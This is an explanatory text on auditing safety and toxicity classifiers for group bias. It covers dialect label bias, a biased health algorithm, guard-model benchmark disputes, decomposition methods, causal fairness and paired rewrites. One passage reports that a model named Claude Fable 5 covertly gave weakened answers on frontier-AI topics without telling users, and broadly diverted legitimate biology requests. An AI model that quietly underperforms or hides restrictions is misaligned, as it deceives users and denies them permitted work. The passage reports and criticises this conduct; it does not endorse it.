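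Sap and colleagues ran a word-based dialect detector over both collections to estimate the probability that each tweet was in AAE. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the first collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the second. No single word accounted for either figure. Correlations with the more serious labels were weak, at −0.06 for "hate speech" in the first collection and 0.14 for "hateful" in the second. Excluding tweets that contained one reclaimed slur lowered the correlation with "hateful" to 0.05.

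These correlations have at least two possible explanations. Annotators may have misread harmless AAE tweets as offensive. Or the search terms may have selected AAE tweets that were ruder than average, in which case the labels could be correct but the sample would be unrepresentative.

The team then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets from the same collection. The first classified 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly classified 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. These error rates were measured against the possibly biased labels, so a classifier that reproduced those labels would have shown no disparity. The classifiers must therefore have exaggerated the association between AAE and offence in their training data. A likely reason is that, in the first collection,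 guessing "offensive" for an ambiguous AAE tweet usually matches its label. Over three quarters of the tweets there are labelled "offensive", and AAE tweets are labelled that way more often than others.

The twofold figure comes from a test on tweets without gold labels. Across 56 million tweets sorted by estimated dialect, the first classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. The second gave "abusive" average probabilities of 24.6% and 11.4%. The difference was smaller across 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race, where Black authors' tweets were about 1.5 times as likely to be classified as offensive. Reading these ratios as bias assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. Sap and colleagues state this assumption but did not test it.

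Their last experiment tested the annotators directly. Online workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the text with the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

| What workers saw | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
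|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of context significantly reduced the ratings for "anyone", but only the race note significantly reduced the ratings for "you". The labels therefore depended on information that the first group of workers lacked.

It is harder to say whether the lower ratings are more accurate. Besides naming a dialect, Sap and colleagues told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave the suffix "-ass" as an example that is harmless in AAE. Workers who just followed these instructions would have lowered their ratings. Sap and colleagues also note that about 75% of the workers were white and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive,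 so it shows that context changes the labels but doesn't establish which labels are right.

### Would different annotators help?

If white annotators misread AAE, recruiting more Black annotators should improve the labels. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found less support for this than they had expected. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts, five of them in AAE, and answered questions about their beliefs. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two ratings per post from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black annotators.

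Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. The links between beliefs and ratings were much weaker for AAE posts. In the first study, racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating AAE posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and no belief or identity significantly predicted how offensive people found them. In the second study, conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. White and Black annotators did not differ in their ratings of AAE posts in either study.

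That result is weak evidence against the simplest version of the label explanation. The first study used only five AAE posts, none with swearing, and only 13% of its participants were Black. Being Black is also a poor stand-in for speaking AAE, and Sap and colleagues suggest choosing annotators who speak it or understand its vocabulary.

They also compared the ratings with scores from Google's Perspective. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. This was a pilot analysis, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

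Later work has confirmed the link between AAE and toxicity labels. *Suum Cuique* (Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) summarises a study of five datasets in which the classifiers trained on them flagged Black-aligned tweets 1.8 to 2.6 times as often as white-aligned ones. It also cites another study that found AAE tweets 3.7 times as likely to be labelled toxic in the larger of the two 2019 collections. All of these studies took their dialect data from the same source, so they would share any errors in it.

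Khalid and colleagues trained models on Reddit comments to recognise how five communities write, then looked for tweets labelled offensive that closely resembled a community's ordinary language. Two African American judges reviewed 50 such tweets, and both rejected the offensive label for 30 and both accepted it for 9. Two South Asian judges reviewed 23 tweets from another dataset, and both rejected the label for 19. The judges split on the rest.

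These numbers suggest that many of the labels are wrong by the communities' own standards, but they don't measure whether mislabelling is more common for these communities than for others. The researchers chose tweets that were likely to be mislabelled, recruited the judges by word of mouth, and had no comparison group. White judges might reject just as many labels on tweets typical of their own communities. When the two African American judges reviewed 80 comments that classifiers had confidently flagged, both agreed with the classifiers on 31 and both disagreed on 27. Many of the flags were therefore right, even by the community's own standards.

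### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best-tested explanation based on labels comes from medicine. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict patients' medical costs.

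The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that this happens because white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, and so run up higher costs.

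*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an audit that used cost as the gold label would have found nothing wrong. The algorithm is like the copying classifier in the invented example, except that the label understates one group's need instead of overstating the group's harmfulness.

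Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the health gap between Black and white patients by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally sick. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the distortion but doesn't predict what a retrained algorithm would do.

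Changing what the algorithm predicted was the more direct test. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on an algorithm that predicted a combination of cost and health. The new algorithm reduced one measure of the bias by 86%.

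Few explanations of safety classifiers' errors have this much evidence. The researchers had a second measure of the outcome, found that the gap appeared on one measure and not the other, and saw it shrink when the target changed. The count of chronic conditions is also flawed, because people with poor access to care receive fewer diagnoses. That would make Black patients look healthier than they are, so the true gap may be larger. The researchers also checked blood pressure and laboratory results, which don't rely on a recorded diagnosis. Harmful speech has no equivalent of a blood test, so it is much harder to confirm or rule out that the labels are at fault.

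### Guard models and disputed benchmarks

Developers of guard models now often argue that benchmark labels make their systems look worse than they are. In *GLiGuard* (May 2026), Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues introduced a small guard model from Fastino Labs. They examined a subset of its errors on five benchmarks and concluded that a substantial share came from ambiguous or incorrect gold labels.

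Some of their examples are convincing. One benchmark labelled a request to find a hit man as safe, so the model's flag counted as a false positive. Another labelled a request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a character in a novel, as unsafe. Some "unsafe" prompts were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one". Annotators had judged these from a whole conversation that the model never saw, so the test may be unfair even if the labels are right.

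Other examples reflect a difference in policy. One benchmark treats people's accounts of their own injuries as unsafe, but Zaratiana and colleagues say there is no clear consensus on that judgement. They infer that the model's true false positive rate is lower than the benchmarks indicate, but they don't report how many errors they inspected or how many they attributed to the labels.

In *HaloGuard 1.0*, a July 2026 report on a guard model from Astroware AI, reviewers compared 1,420 failures on English benchmarks with the developers' own written policy. They classed 731 (51.5%) as benchmark mistakes, 648 as genuine errors and 41 as unresolved. Benchmark mistakes made up 77% of the apparent misses but 3% of the apparent false positives. Correcting them lowered the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

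We would expect the contrast between 77% and 3% if annotators tended to label harmless prompts as harmful, because those mistakes raise the measured miss rate of any classifier that doesn't also make them. The developers also accept that their model was wrong in nearly all of the false positives, which makes their review more credible than one that excused every error.

But the review covered only failures, and this skews the result. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless. A model with HaloGuard's raw error rates would miss 95 of the first group and flag 43 of the second. If its developers review the failures and find that 73 of the 95 missed prompts were really harmless, the miss rate falls to 22 in 927, or 2.4%, and the false positive rate to 43 in 1,073, or 4.0%.

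Now suppose the annotators mislabelled another 50 harmless prompts as harmful, and the model flagged them. Nobody reviews these prompts, because the model and the benchmark agree. They are false positives under the developers' policy, and including them gives a rate of 93 in 1,123, or 8.3%, about twice the raw rate. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures conservative, but a review limited to failures can't support that claim. Such a review has the same defect as a medical study that biopsies only patients with abnormal scans.

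Using the constitution as the standard also favours the developers, who used it to generate the model's training data. A ruling that the model was right therefore mainly confirms that it learned the constitution, and doesn't show that the benchmark was wrong by anyone else's standard. The reviewers classed a Spanish query about how to "stalk" a Facebook photo as safe because looking at public photos is legal, but a reviewer who worked with victims of stalking might disagree. The account of the review also leaves out who the reviewers were and whether they could see the model's verdict.

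Developers can reliably judge whether a model follows their policy, and anyone can spot an absurd label. But developers are a poor source for how many errors remain after correction, because they choose the standard and benefit from a low count. An outside review would be more informative if the reviewers didn't know the benchmark's label or the model's decision, and if the sample included cases where the two agreed.

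Even many wrong labels don't explain a gap between groups unless the labels are worse for one group. *HaloGuard 1.0* also reports that the smaller model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages, compared with 16.2% in its European and Semitic group. Translated prompts that keep the labels of their English originals have the same labelling mistakes in every language, so those mistakes can't explain much of the difference.

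### How to test the labels

The most direct test is to relabel a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages from each group and rescore the same classifier against the new labels. Several native speakers of the language or dialect should judge each message without seeing the original label or the classifier's decision. If the gap between groups shrinks, the old labels had created at least part of it. If it grows, they had hidden part of it. If it stays the same, mislabelled test data probably isn't causing the gap, though mislabelled training data still could be.

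Native speakers may not settle which labels are correct. French annotators, for instance, rejected more than half of the "harmless" labels in the hate-speech test that Sabadin and colleagues used. Language models could relabel the test more cheaply, but they may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

A test of context would repeat the 2019 experiment but separate its two components. It would randomly assign reviewers to see only the text, the text with the dialect's name, or the text with an explanation of what particular words mean to the dialect's speakers. Reviewers should also receive the same kinds of notes for messages in standard English, as a negative control (a comparison in which the suspected cause is absent). If ratings fell just as much for those messages, the notes would be making people more lenient in general.

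Comparing error rates under two definitions of the label shows how much they depend on the question annotators answered. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw only the text called 26.9% of AAE tweets offensive to themselves and 42.5% potentially offensive to anyone. This 15.6-point difference is larger than the effect of either note. An auditor should therefore calculate the gap under both definitions before blaming annotators' ignorance of a dialect.

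The choice of definition is especially important for guard models. HaloGuard's developers score an insult aimed at the model as safe because it doesn't ask for harmful help, while a toxicity benchmark would count that as a miss. If one group's test messages contain more insults and another's contain more dangerous requests, that difference alone could produce a gap in error rates between the groups.

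Auditors can also measure how often annotators disagree about each group's messages. In the 2019 experiment, pairs of workers gave the same answer 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48. If agreement is lower for AAE than for standard English, even a classifier that treats the two alike will appear to make more errors on AAE, because it can't match labels that vary with the annotator.

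High agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, because annotators can share a misunderstanding. Disagreement rates are therefore best used to decide which messages to send for blinded review.

Rescoring tests the audit labels. To find out whether the training labels caused the classifier's mistakes, researchers have to correct those labels and retrain the classifier, as Zhou and colleagues did with some of their AAE tweets.

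## Can comparing similar messages from different groups find the cause?

Platforms and AI companies log the messages their classifiers score and flag. Suppose an auditor finds in one of these logs that a classifier flags 2.9% of the harmless messages from group A and 11.2% of those from group B. The gap is larger than chance would produce, and a review confirms the labels. Group B also writes more about computer security, which the classifier often flags. The obvious next step is to compare B's messages with similar messages from A.

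### Comparing like with like

Stratification is the simplest method. The auditor sorts the harmless messages by subject, compares the two groups' flag rates within each subject, and averages the differences using the same mix of subjects for both groups. This isolates the effect of one factor, such as B's language, only if nothing else that affects the score differs between the groups within a subject. Each subject also needs messages from both groups, and this requirement becomes harder to meet as the auditor sorts by more factors. Ten subjects, five lengths, four types of account and three times of day make 600 cells, and many of them will contain messages from only one group.

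In matching, the auditor pairs each message from B with the most similar one from A and compares how often the classifier flags each side. The auditor drops messages with no close match, so the result applies only to the rest. The auditor can also match messages on the propensity score, the estimated probability that a message with certain features comes from B, or on embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. But embeddings also capture dialect and style, so the closest matches may be the messages in which B's writers sound most like A's. If the classifier penalises B's dialect, it penalises those messages least.

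Regression adjustment uses an equation instead of pairs, for example:

log-odds of a flag = b₀ + b₁·(group B) + b₂·(security) + b₃·(length)

The auditor interprets b₁ as the difference between the groups for messages with the same subject and length. A regression can use every message, even those without a counterpart, because the equation extrapolates to combinations that are missing from the data. But the equation must have the right form. In this equation, membership of B multiplies the odds of a flag by the same amount for every subject. If the true multiple is 2.0 for general messages and 1.3 for security messages, b₁ will correspond to a multiple between the two, which is wrong for both.

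All three methods work only if the auditor has recorded every factor that influences both which group a message comes from and whether the classifier flags it. The auditor cannot confirm this from the log.

### Splitting the gap in two

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two groups' rates into two parts. One part comes from the groups' different composition, and the other from their different rates within each category. The invented figures below, all for harmless messages, produce the totals of 2.9% and 11.2%.

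| Subject | Share of A's messages | Flagged in A | Share of B's messages | Flagged in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 1% | 60% | 2% |
| Security | 10% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 11.2% |

The auditor calculates the part due to subject mix by multiplying the difference in each subject's share by the average of the two flag rates. The part due to different treatment is the difference in flag rates multiplied by the average share.

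Subject mix: (0.60 − 0.90) × 1.5 + (0.40 − 0.10) × 22.5 = 6.3 points

Different treatment: 0.75 × (2 − 1) + 0.25 × (25 − 20) = 2.0 points

Together they make up the 8.3-point gap, about three quarters of which comes from what the groups write about. The subject mix accounts for 5.7 points at A's flag rates and 6.9 at B's, and Kitagawa's method uses the midpoint by convention. The 5.7 is more useful to an engineer because it is the gap that would remain if the classifier treated B exactly as it treats A.

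### Adjustments that mislead

The 2.0 points labeled "different treatment" are only the part of the gap that the recorded subjects don't explain, so they may not reflect different treatment. Suppose security messages are either routine or questions about exploits, and the classifier flags 10% of the first kind and 40% of the second, whoever writes them. If exploit questions make up a third of A's security messages and half of B's, the classifier will flag 20% of A's and 25% of B's, as in the table. A similar difference within general messages could account for the gap there. The classifier would then treat the groups identically, and the whole 8.3 points would come from subject mix.

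An auditor can't rule out every unmeasured factor, but can work out how large a particular one would have to be to explain the difference between the groups, and then look for it. Here, reading 200 harmless security messages from each group would usually show whether exploits make up a third of one set and half of the other.

Adding more controls can make the estimate worse. Suppose a classifier gives higher scores to messages with dialect spellings, and the auditor's regression controls for the number of non-standard spellings in each message. The coefficient for the dialect group will shrink towards zero, because the coefficient for spellings captures the increase. But the spellings are a mediator, meaning the dialect raises the score through them, so controlling for them removes the effect the auditor wanted to measure.

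Controlling for a consequence of flagging can create a gap between groups where there was none. Suppose the classifier flags 100 of 1,000 harmless messages from each of two groups, A and B. Moderators review all the flagged messages and any others that users report, which include 100 from A and 300 from B. If an auditor studies only reviewed messages, the classifier will seem to have flagged 50% of A's messages (100 of 200) and 25% of B's (100 of 400). It seems more lenient towards B because users report more of B's unflagged messages. Statisticians call a factor like review a collider because it has two causes, in this case flags and user reports.

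The auditor needs a theory of how the data arose to decide what to control for. A regression that controls for every variable in the log may be less accurate than one with a single well-chosen control.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) give a general method for making that decision. Their standard diagram includes the group attribute, the outcome, the mediators that the attribute may influence, and the confounders that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it. A gap between groups can then have three parts. The direct effect runs from attribute to outcome without passing through the listed mediators, the indirect effect passes through them, and the spurious effect comes from the confounders.

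They illustrate this with a well-known analysis of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In their simplified model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while the rest apply to arts departments, which admit 10%. Neither considers gender. The overall admission rates are therefore 59% for men and 45% for women, and the entire gap is an indirect effect of gender through the choice of department. A university that ignored departments and gave men a chance of admission 14 percentage points higher than women's could produce the same overall rates.

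The other example is a risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. The score classified non-white defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, by nine percentage points. Prior offences and the severity of the charge are possible mediators. Age and gender are possible confounders, because the racial groups differ in age for reasons other than race affecting age.

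*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives formal definitions, which in the case of a classifier amount to the following:

- **Direct:** the flag rate if the classifier treated people as members of B while they wrote about A's subjects, minus the rate if both treatment and subjects were A's.
- **Indirect:** the flag rate if the classifier treated people as members of A while they wrote about B's subjects, minus the same baseline.
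- **Spurious:** the flag rate that B's actual members would have if they had belonged to A, minus the rate for A's actual members.

In Kitagawa's example, if group membership shapes what people write about and there are no confounders, the direct effect is 4.3 − 2.9 = 1.4 points and the indirect effect is 8.6 − 2.9 = 5.7 points. The remaining 1.2 points come from the interaction of the two effects, because B writes more about the subject on which it also has the larger penalty.

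The same log could also be explained by a software company that employs many people in a region where B's language is common, if their jobs lead them to write about security. Much of the subject part would then be spurious, even though the calculated split would be the same. Plečko and Bareinboim emphasise that data alone can almost never determine which mechanism produced a gap, even with unlimited observations. An analyst also needs assumptions, which a causal diagram expresses by leaving out arrows. Their standard diagram, for instance, assumes that no hidden factor influences both the mediators and the outcome. *Fair Enough?* (2023) adds that finer-grained effects, such as those for an individual, are harder to calculate from observed data and tend to need further assumptions.

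Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that training a model until the total gap is zero is almost never enough to control the separate effects. A direct penalty on one group can remain if another effect favours that group and offsets the penalty.

After an analyst separates the effects, people still have to decide which are acceptable. A university may think it fair to admit students by department, while a critic may point out that social pressure steers women away from science.

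### Biologists and Claude Fable 5

Safeguards can affect a group indirectly, through the subject its members ask about. Anthropic's Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, is a current example. Anthropic reported in the launch announcement that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But they also sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a less capable model, so the average didn't apply to someone who used the model mainly for biology.

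An auditor who compared messages on the same subject would probably find no gap between biologists and other users, because a classifier that receives only the request treats a question about viruses the same whoever asks it. The comparison would also leave out the entire burden on biologists, which comes from the subjects they ask about.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on a more detailed set of rules, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its tests. The improvement mainly benefits students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. The classifier still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic wouldn't count most of these remaining diversions as false positives, because its definition of a harmful request deliberately includes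 research that could be used for good or harm. A well-meaning virologist might well count them as errors. The gap in false positives between researchers and other users therefore depends on whose definition the auditor adopts.

AI researchers encountered a narrower restriction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that at launch Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but that could still cover a large share of one profession's work. After criticism, the company made the restriction visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Visibility also matters for audits, because people can't complain about or appeal a restriction they don't know about.

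Neither of Anthropic's announcements gives rates by occupation or country, so outsiders can't calculate how much of any group's burden comes from its subjects.

### Equal treatment can produce unequal error rates

Even a classifier that reads every message equally well can have very different false positive rates for two groups. Suppose its score is either 0.1 or 0.5 and is calibrated in both groups, so in each group 10% of the messages that score 0.1 are harmful and 50% of those that score 0.5 are. The classifier flags messages that score 0.5.

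| Group | Scored 0.1 | Scored 0.5 | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 900 | 100 | 50 of 860 (5.8%) | 90 of 140 (64.3%) |
| Y | 600 | 400 | 200 of 740 (27.0%) | 60 of 260 (23.1%) |

The false positive rate is almost five times as high for Y, although the threshold and the meaning of the score are the same for both groups. The rate is higher because Y has more messages that are about as likely to be harmful as harmless. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A threshold treats groups equally if it is set at the same level of risk for each, but an error rate is an average over all the messages above or below the threshold, so it depends on how many messages a group has at each level of risk.

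The classifier could equalise the false positive rates by flagging only 86 of Y's 400 high-scoring messages. This would lower Y's false positive rate to 5.8% but raise its miss rate from 23% to 83%. The classifier would also let through messages from Y that it would have flagged if X had written them.

A higher share of harmful messages in one group doesn't always produce this gap. Suppose the classifier's scores for Y's 260 harmful messages had the same distribution as its scores for X's harmful messages, and the same were true of Y's 740 harmless messages and X's harmless ones. The false positive rate would be 5.8% in both groups. But 68% of Y's messages with a score of 0.5 would be harmful, so the score wouldn't be calibrated for Y. When harm is more common in one group, an imperfect score generally can't be calibrated in both groups and give them the same false positive and false negative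 rates.

Calibration within each group is therefore worth checking before blaming the classifier for a gap, but good calibration doesn't rule out a fault in the classifier. Y's 400 high-scoring messages might consist of 200 threats and 200 jokes that any native speaker could tell apart. A score of 0.5 for all of them would be perfectly calibrated, yet the false positives would still occur because the classifier can't distinguish threats from jokes in Y's language.

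Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They found that even models that make the best possible prediction from the available information should not be expected to perform equally well for every group, however large and representative the data. Whether an auditor can explain a difference in performance by controlling for a variable depends on how the groups differ. The table applies four of the paper's cases to a classifier that doesn't receive the writer's group as an input.

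| How the groups differ | In terms of messages | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | They write different texts, but a given text is equally likely to be harmful from either group | The text |
| Label shift | One group writes harmful messages more often, but harmful messages look alike in both groups, as do harmless ones | Whether the message is harmful |
| Outcome shift | They write the same texts, but a given text is harmful more often from one group | Neither is enough |
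| Presentation shift | Harm is equally common, but looks different in each group | Neither is enough |

A reclaimed slur is an example of outcome shift, because the same sentence can be an insult from one writer and a greeting from another. In the last two cases, holding the score fixed would explain the gap if the classifier had access to the writer's group and used that information as well as possible.

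Pfohl and colleagues hold a factor fixed by reweighting the whole population's messages to match one group on that factor, then comparing the result with the group's actual result. In Kitagawa's example, with equal numbers of messages from A and B, the classifier flags 1.4% of general messages and 24% of security messages. Reweighting these messages to B's mix of subjects gives a flag rate of 10.4%. B's actual rate is 11.2%, so 0.8 points remain unexplained. Kitagawa's method leaves 2.0 points unexplained, and the difference arises partly because the whole population includes B, which wrote four fifths of the security messages.

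They tried the method on US census records. When a model predicted whether people earned over $50,000, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups. When it predicted who had public health insurance, those differences generally didn't explain much of the variation, and telling the model each person's group improved its predictions for nearly every group. The same characteristics were evidently related to insurance coverage differently in different groups.

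Two of their warnings apply directly to language. First, a gap that disappears after adjustment doesn't prove that the model is good, because under covariate shift even an arbitrarily bad model passes the test that holds the inputs fixed. Second, when the inputs reveal the group, the groups have no inputs in common to compare. No Arabic message also appears among the Hebrew ones, so an auditor can't hold the full text fixed while varying the language. The auditor has to hold a summary fixed instead, such as the subject, and then argue that it captures everything that matters.

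### Can membership of a group be a cause?

All these methods assume that a person could have belonged to a different group. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the usual test for whether race caused worse treatment, which is to consider how a person would have been treated if only their race had been different. Many scholars doubt that this question makes sense. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute can't be a cause in an experiment, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit.

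Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, respond by proposing that race be treated as a bundle of elements, some of which researchers can vary. They recommend two designs. In one, researchers expose people to a racial cue and measure their reaction. In the other, researchers use differences within a group to estimate the effect of a single element. An auditor of a toxicity classifier could use the second design to compare posts by Black authors who write in AAE with posts by Black authors who don't, which would hold race fixed while varying dialect. The posts might still differ in subject, so the auditor would need the adjustments described above.

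Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, suggest studying the perception of race instead of race itself. A decision-maker's perception also happens at a specific time, so researchers can control for anything settled before it but not for anything that follows from it. Controlling for later events produces post-treatment bias, as with the messages that moderators reviewed.

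Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the approach of comparing cases that differ only in race. She accepts that researchers can vary signs of race, as when they send employers identical applications under different names, but she objects that such experiments reduce race to its signs. If, as most academics say they believe, racial categories are the product of slavery, segregation and other social practices, then race affects the meaning of a person's other characteristics. Wearing a hoodie, for example, can get one person killed and have no consequences for someone of another race. In that case, two people who differ "only" in race are not otherwise identical in the way the experiment requires. She also argues that a causal test alone cannot establish discrimination, because calling an act discriminatory involves a moral judgement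 about why it is wrong.

*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) raises the same objection to causal methods in machine learning that vary race while holding everything else fixed.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends experiments that change the name on an application. Changing the name manipulates a signal of race, and the result is informative because employers treat the name as evidence of race. On this account, the experiments can detect discrimination even if race is socially constructed. Weinberger concedes that deciding what counts as a signal of race takes sociological and moral judgement. He also criticises Greiner and Rubin for replacing race with perceived race, since an employer's perception of an applicant's race today can't explain how past discrimination affected the applicant's qualifications.

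Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with discriminatory treatment, which matters because courts may rely on studies that do this. *Causal agnosticism about race* argues that we should withhold judgement on whether race is a cause because the conditions for inferring causation often aren't met for race.

A text classifier receives only words, so an engineer who wants to repair one can change the words and see what moves the score without deciding whether race is a cause. Kohler-Hausmann is right that this measurement won't show whether the resulting gap in scores is discrimination.

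Engineers also face her objection in practice. To test the effect of dialect, they need two messages that differ only in dialect. But the "-ass" suffix is harmless in AAE and may sound rude in standard English, and a reclaimed slur has no neutral equivalent. Removing such words changes the tone or meaning as well as the dialect. Paired rewrites avoid the unmeasured differences between writers that undermine comparisons of logged messages, but their reliability depends on how well the rewriter keeps the rest of the message the same.

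## Is it the dialect, or something that comes with it?

An auditor who suspects that a classifier penalises a dialect can rewrite a standard English message in that dialect and run the classifier on both versions. This is called a paired rewrite, and the two versions should differ only in the attribute under test. The subject, request and gold label stay the same, and the comparison doesn't involve writers with different habits. Differences between groups of people therefore can't explain a difference in the flags, but any other change the rewriter made could.

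### How to read a set of pairs

Speakers of a dialect write the most natural versions, but using them is slow and expensive, and two speakers may reword the same message differently. Rules, such as replacing "isn't" with "ain't", apply the same change to every text, so the auditor knows exactly what changed, but the result may be a sentence no one would write. Language models can produce thousands of fluent rewrites, but they may add features the auditor didn't ask for, such as slang.

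Suppose an auditor has 2,400 harmless messages rewritten and gets these invented results:

| | Flagged in dialect | Not flagged in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in standard English | 220 | 20 |
| Not flagged in standard English | 60 | 2,100 |

The false positive rate is 11.7% in dialect and 10.0% in standard English, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could have produced the gap, and it uses only the 80 pairs in which the two versions got different results. If the rewriting made no difference, each of those pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the split would be about 40 to 40. The test statistic is

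χ² = (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

Chance would produce a value this large about eight times in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.9 to 2.4 points. If the auditor had treated the two sets as unrelated messages, the same rates would have given a p-value of 0.06. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation that comes from some messages being riskier than others.

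Any report of the gap should include the number of messages flagged only in dialect and the number flagged only in standard English. If both counts were 100, the gap would be zero, even though rewriting had changed the outcome for one message in twelve. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If a language model ends hundreds of its rewrites with the same slang phrase, those pairs mostly show how the classifier responds to that phrase.

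Researchers have also built pairs in which the correct answer changes. Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that changed the correct label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had workers revise film reviews just enough to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did poorly on the revised ones. An audit of dialect needs pairs like these too, because a filter that flags nothing would pass every test that changes only the dialect.

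Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) supply a formal definition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to an attribute if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if the attribute had the value z, and z′ is any other value. They prove that invariance leaves a pattern in ordinary, unpaired data, and that the pattern depends on how the data arose. In the simplest case where the text determines the label, as when annotators judge what they read, scores should have the same distribution in both dialects. Where the label determines the text, as when an intention to threaten produces the words, the distributions should match among harmful messages and, separately, among harmless ones. A classifier can show the right pattern without being invariant, so the pattern can refute invariance but not prove it. Paired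 rewrites test the definition itself, provided each rewrite is what the same person would have written in the other dialect.

### Identity words, swearing and grammar

Early work on this kind of bias changed one word at a time. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) put identity words such as "gay" and "Muslim" into sentence templates and scored the sentences with a classifier trained on Wikipedia discussion comments. Harmless sentences scored very differently depending on the word. In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

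They then added Wikipedia passages containing the identity words to the training data, assuming that Wikipedia articles are not toxic. As a negative control, they trained another model with the same amount of randomly chosen text added. The differences between identity words shrank with the targeted passages but not with the random ones, so extra data alone did not produce the improvement.

A dialect is harder to test than an identity word because it changes vocabulary, spelling and grammar together. Sap and colleagues found that no single word accounted for the link between AAE and offensive labels. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these features. They trained two classifiers on two collections of labelled tweets that Sap and colleagues had examined, then ran them on 50,000 tweets that a dialect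 detector had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE.

To test the effect of swearing, they replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning, producing about 6,000 pairs. The table adds together each classifier's two harmful categories, since a tweet can move from "hate" to "abusive" and still be flagged.

| AAE tweets | First classifier: offensive or hate | Second classifier: abusive or hate |
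|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 29.4% | 25.3% |
| About 6,000 with swearing | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| The same tweets, reworded | 66.0% | 56.5% |

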